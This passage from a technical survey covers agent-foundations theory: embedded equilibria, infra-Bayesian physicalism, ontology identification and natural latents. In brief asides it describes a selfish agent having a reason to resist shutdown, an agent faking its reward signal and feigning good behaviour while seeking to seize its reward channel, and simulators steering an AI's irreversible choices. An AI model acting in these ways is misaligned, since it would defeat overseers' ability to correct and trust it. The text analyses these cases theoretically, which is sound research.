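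A dualistic agent can also reach cooperation if it gives enough prior weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. It then cooperates because it falsely believes that its own cooperation causes the other agent's. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that when agents don't know the causal structure of their game, embedded and dualistic agents can justify the same behaviour. They consider the embedded agent's prior easier to defend, because a universe containing two copies of an agent is simple, while an environment that copies the agent's moves looks ad hoc.

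### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a different action assumes that the others' actions will stay the same. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how the others' choices are linked to its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also use the same method to judge actions that none of them takes.

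If agents in a repeated game have the real universe among their hypotheses and give every possible history positive probability, they come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share a prior, their behaviour approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

The agents need a way to evaluate actions they are certain not to take, because conditioning on such an action means dividing by zero, as in the five-and-ten problem. Once the twins are certain to cooperate, the probability that one cooperates given that the other defects is 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by first assuming that both cooperate with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$, then letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. At every stage, an agent that considers defecting can expect the other to defect too, so cooperating remains the better choice.

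But one could also assign the probability $\varepsilon$ to the case in which the agent defects and its twin cooperates. The agent would then expect 3 from defecting, and cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The twins can't learn from experience which version is right, because neither of them ever defects. They have to know that they are copies from the prior, or from earlier rounds in which being copies made a difference.

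Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are also uncertain about their rewards, any set of deterministic strategies, in every environment, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each agent need only believe that any other action would be a disaster. Similarly, Garrabrant's agent kept taking the five-dollar bill because of a false belief about the ten. More active exploration, such as Thompson sampling, might free such agents, but Meulemans and colleagues leave its use with linked beliefs to future research.

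### The Reflective Universal Inductor

These convergence results need a class of universes that includes the agents themselves. Joint AIXI, which also predicts its own actions, lacks such a class. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide one, and they also construct an alternative, the Reflective Universal Inductor. It comes with an oracle that answers queries about whether the probability that the next bit is $b$ after history $h$ is greater than $p$. This probability is the inductor's own forecast, a Solomonoff-style average over programs that can query the same oracle. The inductor can therefore predict a world containing agents that use it to predict one another. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one such inductor exists for every suitable prior, though there may be more than one.

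The two constructions have different drawbacks:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a program can ask about | The output of any program that uses the oracle | The inductor's own forecast |
| Programs that never finish | The oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | Their missing probability is left out of the forecast |
| Priors | Different agents can have different priors | All agents have the same prior |
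| Planning | Unlimited | A limited number of steps ahead |

A program must fix the number of questions it will ask before it asks any, which limits planning, but an agent can still plan further ahead as time goes on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizons grow without limit approach an equilibrium. Their proof doesn't require the condition that is a problem for Self-AIXI.

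Meulemans and colleagues suggest the embedded agent as a theoretical model of AI agents built on foundation models, large networks that learn to predict sequences of actions and observations together. Several agents may run on the same network, in which case they resemble the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. Developers usually start with the predictive network and adjust it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever worked in the past. Meulemans and colleagues would prefer agents to use their predictions to anticipate how others will change. The theorems don't apply directly to such systems, because no trained network can compute the average the theorems concern, which is taken over infinitely many programs with access to an oracle.

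The theory also assumes that nothing interferes with how the agent makes its decisions. Meulemans and colleagues define the real universe as the agent's strategy combined with an environment that responds to its actions. Some hypotheses may describe a robot that someone rewires halfway through its life, and the inductor could learn to predict such a robot. But the theorems about equilibria assume that the agent keeps choosing by the same method. They don't help a robot decide what to do about an anvil that would damage the part that makes its choices.

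## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: beliefs about which computations the universe runs

The universes in Meulemans and colleagues' theory produce an agent's actions as well as its observations, but both are still symbols in a fixed format. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesianism, proposed a theory without this format in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). In their theory, a hypothesis describes the physical universe and gives no special place to anyone's actions or observations. The agent has to find itself in that universe by working out where its own program is running.

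### The charges against dualistic agents

Kosoy and Appel first object that a dualistic agent needs very long hypotheses. The laws of physics describe fields or particles, so the agent needs a bridge rule to translate them into pixels on its camera. They think this rule probably takes more bits to write down than the laws do. A simplicity prior makes sense because the world seems to follow simple laws, but even the true hypothesis isn't simple once it includes a bridge rule.

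The extra length adds only a fixed number of bits to the bound on the agent's total log loss, so a defender of Solomonoff induction can reply that it hardly matters. Kosoy and Appel answer that it may be a bigger problem for practical learners. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for entering the right password of $n$ binary digits. The password adds just $n$ bits to the true hypothesis, but the agent may need $2^n$ attempts to find it, which is about a million for 20 digits. The example shows that a short description can take a long time to learn, although a bridge rule should be easier to learn than a password, since a wrong guess at a password reveals almost nothing.

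The second charge is that dualistic agents worry about the wrong events. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel turns black. An all-black picture is simple to describe in terms of the agent's observations, so the agent needs few extra bits to specify a hypothesis in which physics is normal until the picture turns black and electromagnetism then doubles in strength. If the exception takes 20 bits, this hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and no observation counts against it until the towel lands. A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, because the laws of nature would have to treat one camera differently from every other object in the universe. A weight of a millionth matters only when the stakes are very high, but the agent has similar doubts about every other simple event it might observe.

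The third objection is that a dualistic agent takes its own existence for granted, so a theory gains nothing by explaining how the agent came about. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, and people count this in its favour. A dualistic agent could not, though it could still learn about evolution from fossils and bacteria.

In her AXRP interview, Kosoy raises a stranger objection, based on an argument by Christiano. In this scenario, the inhabitants of a universe with simple laws want to influence ours. They simulate everything that a powerful AI in our universe sees and record the results somewhere that is easy to describe in terms of their physics. The AI then has a short bridge rule for being in their simulation and a long one for being in the real world. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, it gets about $10^{30}$ times the weight of the true hypothesis.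 The simulators can match our universe exactly until the AI faces a choice it can't undo, such as replacing its own program, and then make it expect a disaster unless it does what they want. Kosoy admits that this sounds absurd but says it seems more convincing the more one thinks about it. Her own theory still allows simulation hypotheses but removes the advantage of a shorter bridge rule.

### Programs, physical states and the bridge transform

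A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism combines beliefs about computation with beliefs about physics. The beliefs about computation concern a finite list of programs, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all ways of assigning an output to each program. If there are two programs and each can output 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four members. Kosoy calls each member a computational universe. Only one of them is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. Even programs that never halt are assigned an output, which is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

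For the second, let $\Phi$ be a set of physical states, each a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one can describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

The hypothesis, $\Theta$, is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. As elsewhere in infra-Bayesianism, the agent plans for the worst distribution in the set. The link between the computational universe and the physical state matters most. For example, someone who starts a program may not know what it will output or what number will appear on the screen, but they know that the two will match.

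The bridge transform uses these links to determine which programs the universe runs. It extends each pair of a computational universe $y$ and a physical state $x$ with a set $\alpha$ of the computational universes that the physical history does not rule out. If every member of $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) uses the example of 7 × 9. If $\alpha$ contains one computational universe in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42, then nobody has ever calculated 7 × 9 or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

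A distribution over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ belongs to the transform of $\Theta$ if it meets two conditions:

1. The computational universe $y$ is always a member of $\alpha$.
2. Take any rule $s$ that turns each computational universe into some computational universe. Replace every $y$ with $s(y)$, discard the cases in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must belong to $\Theta$.

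The second condition means that if a hypothesis allows a belief, it also allows any belief obtained by changing mathematical facts that the physical world has not registered. Because some cases drop out, the remaining probabilities may add up to less than one, so Kosoy and Appel also allow these incomplete distributions in their sets.

### One program and one lamp

Suppose there is a single program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a lamp that is dark or lit. The agent has no probabilities for the program's output. It considers two hypotheses:

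| | If the program outputs 0 | If the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | The lamp is dark | The lamp is lit |
| Unconnected | The lamp is dark | The lamp is dark |

Under the connected hypothesis, suppose the output is 1 and the lamp is lit. If the universe weren't running the program, $\alpha$ would contain both outputs, so we could replace the 1 with a 0. That would give an output of 0 with a lit lamp, which the hypothesis rules out. So $\alpha$ contains only the output 1, and the universe is running the program. Under the unconnected hypothesis, the same replacement gives an output of 0 with a dark lamp, which the hypothesis allows, so the universe needn't be running the program.

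There are also cases in between. Suppose the lamp is lit 30% of the time if the output is 0 and 80% of the time if it is 1. Whatever the output, the lamp is lit at least 30% of the time and dark at least 20% of the time, so the two distributions overlap by 50%. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability one can give to the program not running:

$$P_{\max}(\text{not running}) = \sum_{x} \min\bigl(P(x \mid 0),\, P(x \mid 1)\bigr).$$

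The lamp test helps answer what it means for a universe to contain an algorithm, a question Soares left open. Hutter's string of all the binary numbers includes a full record of every finite computation, but the string would be the same whatever any of those computations output. By this test, nothing about the string implies that it is running them.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

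Kosoy says the theory can't work with ordinary probabilities, because the bridge transform would then imply that more or less every program is always running.

Suppose, for example, that the lamp stays dark whatever the program outputs, and a Bayesian gives each output a probability of 50%. If the program isn't running, the second condition lets us replace every 0 with a 1. The output 1 then has a probability of 100%, which contradicts the Bayesian's 50%. The only complete probability distributions that pass the test are therefore ones in which the program runs, even though the program doesn't affect the lamp. The infra-Bayesian avoids this problem because its set contains every distribution over the two outputs, so the replacement turns one member of the set into another.

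Ordinary probabilities would also lead the agent to bad decisions. To judge an action, the agent keeps only the part of its belief in which its program outputs that action, and calculates the expected loss. Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better. If a Bayesian agent is certain that it won't take an action, that part of its belief is empty and the expected loss is zero, the lowest possible. The agent would therefore rate most highly the actions it was sure it wouldn't take. This is another form of the divide-by-zero problem in the five-and-ten example. If the agent's set instead leaves its own actions completely open, the set still contains a full probability distribution for every action.

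### How the agent finds itself

The agent's code is a program $G$ that takes a history $h$ of past actions and observations and outputs the next action. The agent observes $h$ at some point if and only if the universe runs $G$ on $h$.

Suppose a robot wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares what the universe would be like if its program $G$, given a red room as input, output "raise the left arm" with what it would be like if $G$ output "raise the right arm". If the two universes differ, perhaps because a different metal arm goes up, then the universe runs $G$ on that input and the robot can expect to see a red room. The hypothesis doesn't need to specify which object is the robot or how atoms turn into colours. The robot does need to know its own code, but any program can obtain this with the technique that lets a quine print its own source code.

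A towel over the robot's camera no longer causes a problem, because a physical law that changed when the camera went black would have to pick out the robot. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would add about as many bits to the hypothesis as there are in the robot's entire code. Hypotheses also have more influence on the robot's choices if they make its existence likely. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the robot has a 90% chance of existing under one and a 1% chance under the other. Its choices make a difference only if it exists, so the first hypothesis has about 90 times as much influence. Hypotheses in which the universe runs $G$ on every possible input usually have little influence, because every outcome happens whatever the robot does.

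In Kosoy's theory, the universe either runs a program on a given input or it doesn't, perhaps with some probability in between, so the number of copies makes no difference. She defends this with a series of cases. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of an AI. It is less clear how many copies there are if the servers stand side by side, if a single computer calculates every byte twice in case of errors, or if it just has thicker wires.

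A dualistic agent could in principle discover all this as one more hypothesis about its observations. But the hypothesis would have to include the agent's own code, and Kosoy and Appel argue that highly intelligent agents have long programs, so it would start with very little weight. AIXI can't represent the hypothesis at all, because no finite program computes AIXI. By the same argument in reverse, an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to the hypothesis that it is separate from the world.

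### Policies and losses

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent supposes that $G$ outputs $\pi(h)$ for each history $h$ that the agent could really have reached. For a history to count, the universe must have run $G$ on every earlier part of it, and $G$ must have output the actions that the agent remembers taking. If the agent uses an external computer for its calculations, the results it remembers must also be correct. A history that includes sleep can still count, because it continues from the same point afterwards. The agent excludes other histories because someone might run its code on made-up memories. If it had to account for its actions in those cases, it could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn.

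Let $C_\pi$ be the set of pairs $(y, \alpha)$ in which $G$ follows $\pi$ on all such histories. If the prior gives weight $\zeta_i$ to the hypothesis $\Theta_i$, the agent chooses the policy with the lowest value of

$$L(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta_i \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[L(y, \alpha)\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ ranges over the members of $\Theta_i$'s transform that give positive probability only to pairs in $C_\pi$.

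The loss depends on what programs output and which ones the universe runs, but not directly on the physical state. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so a loss that depended on physical states would again need a rule for translating between one hypothesis's $\Phi$ and another's. Kosoy accepts that, as a consequence, the agent does not distinguish a thing from a faithful simulation of it.

A selfish agent cares about which inputs the universe runs the agent's code on. Kosoy and Appel define its loss as that of its best-off copy. If that copy's history stops early, they fill in the rest with the worst possible continuation. Unlike the anvil robot, a physicalist robot can represent its processor as the thing that runs $G$. It can therefore foresee that crushing the processor would end its history, and it counts that as the worst possible future.

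Kosoy and Appel check the theory by applying it to an ordinary dualistic environment. They prove that every policy has the same expected loss as in the standard account, as long as the environment doesn't run the agent's code on histories that never happen.

### The monotonicity principle

The main objection arises from the lamp example. Under the unconnected hypothesis, the universe needn't be running the program, but the agent can't be sure that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the lamp might reveal a tiny part whose behaviour depends on the program's output. In her interview, Kosoy imagines that something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people without our knowing.

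The agent can't usefully want a program not to run, because it plans for the worst case, which is always that the program runs anyway. Kosoy and Appel conclude that running more programs must never increase the loss, a requirement they call the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Let $R$ be the program that decides what the agent does after seeing the red room, and $G$ the one for the green room. The universe may run neither, one or both, and the principle requires

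$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(R) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(G) \ge L(\text{both}).$$

Suppose the red room is agony and the agent's designer ignores the principle. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent will then act as if each loss were the highest one found in any case where the universe runs at least the same programs:

| What the universe runs | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
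|---|---|---|
| Neither program | 0 | 10 |
| Only the red room | 10 | 10 |
| Only the green room | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The designer wanted an agent that would rather not exist than be in agony, but this one is indifferent between the two.

In a forum exchange that begins *Could you explain what the monotonicity principle is*, Kosoy explains that the principle makes the destruction of the universe always the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate new world can never make things worse, however horrible that world is. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself can never be bad. Kosoy and Appel note that such an agent would have a reason to resist being shut down.

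People don't seem to think this way, since they can easily imagine fates worse than death. When someone asked how the theory could describe people, Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." She and Appel had listed four possibilities. They thought the most plausible was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but people aren't perfect physicalists, since they took centuries to stop regarding their minds as special. The second possibility is that something is wrong with the mathematics. The third is that no agent can be certain that death is the end, so someone who prefers death to agony may think a tolerable afterlife is possible. The fourth is to accept the principle and its consequences.

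The first answer would explain why people break the principle, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong to do so. The third makes a preference about suffering depend on a belief about the afterlife, though many people who hold the preference are confident there is no afterlife.

Kosoy and Appel also ask how much harm the principle would cause if an AI used this theory to serve a person's goals. The AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and an even worse future, but they think something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create separate worlds to suit different people, and underestimate how bad this is if Alice's world contains things Bob regards as atrocities. They expect such cases to be rare but say the question needs more careful analysis. In a review a year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the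 theory.

### A bridge transform without monotonicity

The 2025 post describes a solution and credits Kosoy with all the mathematics. The solution resembles the second of the four possibilities, which was to change the formalism. A new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the distributions in the old transform that have as few programs running as possible. The universe then runs a program only if the hypothesis gives a reason why it must. In the unconnected lamp example, the agent can now conclude that the program isn't running, and a designer can make the agent prefer that outcome. A selfish agent with several copies also no longer has to judge its situation only by its best-off copy.

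Kosoy and Appel wanted to ensure that learning more would never reopen possibilities the agent had ruled out, but the conservative transform loses this property. Suppose the lamp is always dark and the agent knows nothing about the program's output. The transform then implies that the universe isn't running the program. If the agent learns that the output is 1, replacing the 1 with a 0 would contradict what it knows, so the transform now implies that the universe is running the program.

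The later verdict makes some sense. Kosoy and Appel had already pointed out that an agent is part of the universe, so once it knows a fact, the physical world contains a record of that fact. The earlier verdict is harder to defend, because the agent went from complete ignorance to certainty that the lamp and the program were unrelated. Kosoy thinks the old principle is still partly right, in that an agent can learn that the universe is running a program but can't become confident that it isn't.

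### Whether an embedded agent can have the truth in its prior

Kosoy was not surprised that the theory needs sets of distributions. In her view, realizability fails by definition for an agent that is part of the universe, because the agent can't have a full description of something larger than itself. The 2025 post gives a similar reason, that an embedded agent with a single probability distribution can't in general assign positive probability to the true state of the universe.

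Earlier results show that being part of the world isn't enough to establish this. By Kleene's theorem, a program can store an exact description of a world that contains it if the world's laws and starting state are short enough. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used a reflective oracle to construct agents whose priors give positive probability to worlds containing agents as powerful as themselves.

One way those agents differ from the ones Kosoy has in mind is that they consult an oracle that no computer can fully reproduce, so they don't have to compute their predictions on hardware that is part of the world. A bounded agent does have to, so Soares's limited inductor, which runs every hypothesis itself, leaves out every world that contains it.

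Kosoy says in the interview that agents can't all have the truth about one another among their hypotheses, because that would create a kind of paradox. Matching pennies shows that she is right about purely deterministic players, but players who share a reflective oracle avoid the paradox because the oracle can answer at random.

Finally, a program with the same oracle must be able to produce everything else in the world. If the world contains a predictor with a stronger oracle, the agent's prior may still leave out the true hypothesis.

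So the statement is a sensible assumption about any agent that someone could build, though it isn't true by definition. Physicalism has a separate reason to use sets of distributions, and the results about reflective oracles don't affect it. A Bayesian that had the truth in its prior would still conclude that the universe runs a program that has no effect on the lamp.

### The application to quantum mechanics

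Quantum mechanics was an obvious test for the theory, since physicists agree on its predictions but not on what it implies about the world or its observers. In the 2022 interview, Kosoy described a preliminary solution based on the Born rule, which gives the probability of each result when someone measures a single quantity, such as a particle's position. In her hypothesis, every measurable quantity has a value and follows the Born rule, but there are no constraints on the correlations between quantities. The worst case is then a universe that runs as few programs as possible. She believed this would reproduce the usual predictions, with only one copy of each observer except in unusual experiments.

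*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) applies infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics, using a simple agent that consists of a policy and a memory tape. It compares the results with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which the quantum state collapses to a single outcome whenever the agent makes an observation. Contrary to what was hoped, the two don't always agree on the probability that the agent never makes a given series of observations, and the universe can run several copies of the agent that have seen different things. The post therefore classes infra-Bayesian physicalism as a version of the many-worlds interpretation.

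A weaker result does hold. If an event is very unlikely according to the Born rule, the highest probability that no copy of the agent observes it is close to 1, and if the event is very likely, that probability is close to 0. The post uses the probability that no copy observes the event because the highest probability that some copy observes it is always 1. This follows from the monotonicity principle, since the agent can never rule out that the universe is running its program on some input. Both false claims might still hold in the limit where the agent has very many actions to choose from.

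### What the agent can learn

The original theory had no guarantees about learning, and the 2025 post calls this its biggest gap now that monotonicity is gone. Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning. She thinks an agent can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because some experiments are traps it can't recover from. But it can learn mathematics by running programs, and the more it knows about their outputs, the better it can plan with its existing beliefs about physics.

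Her proposed agent has three parts. A Learner sends programs to a Simulator, which runs them and reports the results, much as a person thinks a plan through. After this training phase, the Learner writes a program for a Controller, which deals with the outside world. As training gets longer, the Learner's average loss should approach that of the best policy available. The Learner has to choose some experiments at random, because if the adversary Murphy could predict which cases it would test, he could make only those cases behave well.

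Kosoy has not yet proved that any agent meets this standard. The definition deliberately ignores the side effects of the Simulator's calculations, because an agent can't experiment freely if each experiment may do harm. The danger in Soares's Heating Up game is such a side effect, so an agent could meet Kosoy's standard and still lose all the prizes because its Simulator ran too hot.

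## Goals written in terms of an outdated model

Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines losses over computations, so an agent can change its theory of physics without translating its goals. But most goals people might give a machine are about things like money, aircraft or human beings. Someone has to specify where these appear in the agent's model, and a better model may not contain them.

### The diamond example

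Soares chooses a goal that looks easy to define: making diamond. The agent's score at any moment is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so a one-carat diamond scores about $10^{22}$. The total score adds this up over time.

If AIXI has a camera, its programmers know that the output of any program on its list is a forecast of the camera's signal, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. A successful program might simulate every atom in the room, but it wouldn't label any of them "carbon", and another program might make the same forecasts in a completely different way.

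The ontology identification problem is to find a rule that takes any model $M$ the agent might adopt, and any history $h$ of the world that $M$ can describe, and returns

$$U_M(h) = \text{the amount of diamond in } h.$$

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, gives two possible reasons why this is hard. The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find it in the agent's model.

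Programmers who want an agent to make diamond could allow it only models with labelled atoms. Suppose they know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so every hypothesis describes a universe of indivisible atoms, with each carbon atom labelled 6. Counting diamond is then easy. But the real universe follows quantum physics, and experiments will eventually rule out the simple atomic universes. According to Arbital, the best remaining hypothesis would probably describe a gigantic computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer and ignore the diamond in ours.

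In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says that an agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model in which its goal is no longer well defined. A sensible person with a goal about carbon atoms would resolve such a crisis by deciding that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes the general principle that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value.

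The principle doesn't settle every case. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't specify whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities we value in people but not others. Any rule for translating goals has to cover such cases, and choosing how is partly a value judgement.

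### Rewarding observations

AIXI avoids the translation because its goal is defined by a numerical reward that arrives with each observation. The reward channel stays the same however much AIXI's model of the world changes.

However, the agent then has a reason to control the channel. Soares imagines an agent that gets a reward whenever its camera shows smiling human faces. A capable agent would put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Better sensors would only make a convincing fake harder to produce, and the agent pursues the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward.

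Human supervisors could punish the agent for tampering with its reward, but an agent that has learned they control the reward can behave well while it looks for a way to take that control from them. De Blanc therefore wants the goal to refer directly to the world outside the agent, which brings back the problem of translating the goal when the agent's model changes.

### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works out a translation for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, the world moves to a new state with probabilities given by a table $T^x$, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities given by a table $A$. The old model has tables $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

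The method looks for two probabilistic maps. The first, $\phi$, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the second, $\psi$, goes the other way. Good maps let either model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The best maps minimise

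$$\sum_x \Bigl[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Bigr] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

where $D$ is the extra log loss from using the translated predictions instead of the model's own, added up over all starting states. A new state $j$ then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_1(j) = \sum_i U_0(i)\,\phi_{ij}.$$

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search found several locally best pairs of maps. In the best pair from ten runs, the ends map to the ends, and the middle square of the new model maps to the second and third squares of the old one with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end keeps its utility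 of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

The split didn't matter there, because neither of those old squares had any value. If the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the square to its right.

An even smaller example shows how arbitrary the result can be. Suppose an agent believes that a tank of water is either cold or hot, and values cold water at 0 and hot water at 1. A light shows blue if the water is cold and red if it is hot. In a better model, the water can also be warm, in which case the light is equally likely to be blue or red. The agent's only action is to wait, which leaves the water as it is.

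Cold maps to cold and hot maps to hot, but two different maps for warm water are tied for best:

| New state | Chance of a red light | Utility under the first map | Utility under the second map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Warm | 50% | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Hot | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The tie is unavoidable because swapping hot with cold and red with blue leaves both models unchanged. The total extra loss is higher with an even split for warm water, which would treat the two sides alike, at about 3.6 bits compared with 3.1. Translating between the models and back loses less information when a single old state stands in for most of the warm cases.

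The choice of map affects what the agent does. Offered either warm water or a coin flip between hot and cold, an agent with the first map takes the warm water, while one with the second takes the coin flip. The maps depend only on how the states behave, so the method cannot determine which choice the goal's author would have wanted.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's possible actions and observations never change, and he leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors.

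### Models at several levels of detail

An agent smaller than its world can't model everything atom by atom, so it needs several models and a way of moving between them. In Arbital's example, an agent would picture an aeroplane as having wings when thinking about flight and as made of atoms when thinking about chemistry.

Models of the world can contradict each other. A gram of water can be halved forever if water is modelled as a continuous fluid, but only about 75 times if it is modelled as molecules. MIRI points out that such a conflict may be harmless, since everyone knows the fluid model is approximate, or it may be a sign that one of the models needs revising. Standard probability theory does little to help tell these cases apart or decide when to switch to the more detailed model.

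A world model with several levels also makes goals more stable. People cared about their friends before anyone knew about atoms, and still did after physicists replaced the classical model of the atom with a quantum one. According to MIRI, we can keep our values through such changes because we don't define them at the lowest level. That doesn't help if the high-level model changes too, as it would for someone who stopped believing in souls.

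*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions the assumption that a rational agent's goal must be a function of the complete physical state of the universe. An agent could instead have expectations about how good various events would be, described in whatever terms it uses to think about them. If its theory of physics changed, it would not have to redefine its goal over a new set of physical states, but it would still have to decide how good the newly described events are.

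### Natural latents

People with different models of the world do understand one another. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation between two agents' concepts is guaranteed to exist.

They represent a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that appears in an agent's model but that the agent doesn't observe directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that can be observed. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

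1. Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
2. Redundancy: either part is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it in any sizeable region, and once you know it, the positions of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in a distant one.

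Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every outcome of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that meets the mediation condition. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

Alice's latent must be natural. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since learning $X_1$ again tells you nothing new, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ too, which gives redundancy. Conversely, if you can read Alice's latent from either part, it is information the parts share, and everything they share has to go through Bob's latent.

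The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does it again. The two results nearly always agree, and the second batch of flips leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines this result to within about 0.12 bits.

The second half of the argument doesn't need Alice's latent to meet the mediation condition, so it applies to diamond. Testing either half of a stone can show whether it is diamond. If a new theory makes the same predictions about those tests, and its latents explain everything the two halves have in common, then those latents must determine whether the stone is diamond. This is good evidence that the concept can survive a change of physical theory. But the theorem doesn't identify the function that picks out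 diamond in the new theory, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words match which latents.

Many concepts don't meet the theorem's conditions. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are single readings of a hidden bit, and each is wrong one time in ten. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit, so if Alice explains the readings by that bit and Bob uses the first reading as his latent, Bob can't recover Alice's latent from his own. The theorem also requires the agents to divide the world into the same two parts and to make at least roughly the same predictions about them, so it doesn't cover cases where the new theory corrects the old one's predictions.

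A second definition of a natural latent lets the latent contain some randomness of its own. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025 that whenever such a latent exists, so does one that meets the stricter definition almost as well, but one step was invalid. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, gives a new proof, in which the errors grow by at most a factor of 1,771. He produced it with the help of language models and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. Contributors in the comments have since lowered the factor to 96 and shown that the best possible factor is at least 1.948. With a factor of 96, if a latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a stricter one exists with an error below 0.1 bits.

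Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to models with many latents, each attached to the observations it helps to explain. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. Some latents describe a cluster and others a group. In a perfect condensation, any one observation determines every latent attached to it. If two agents both have perfect condensations, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the more general latents above it. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case.

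### Extracting a world model from an agent's behaviour

An agent must have a model before anyone can look for diamonds in that model. Some AI systems learn what to do without building an explicit one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind still has a model implicit in its choices, and that an outsider can extract it.

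The environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes in full. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order. A goal's depth is the number of steps in it. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

The extraction works by offering the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a push opens a certain door. They give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it steps left first, the door must then open at most $k$ times in exactly 100 pushes. If it steps right first, the door must open more than $k$ times in those 100 pushes. If each push works 30% of the time, an optimal agent steps right for every $k$ up to 29 and left from 30 onwards. The switch shows that the probability is about 0.3.

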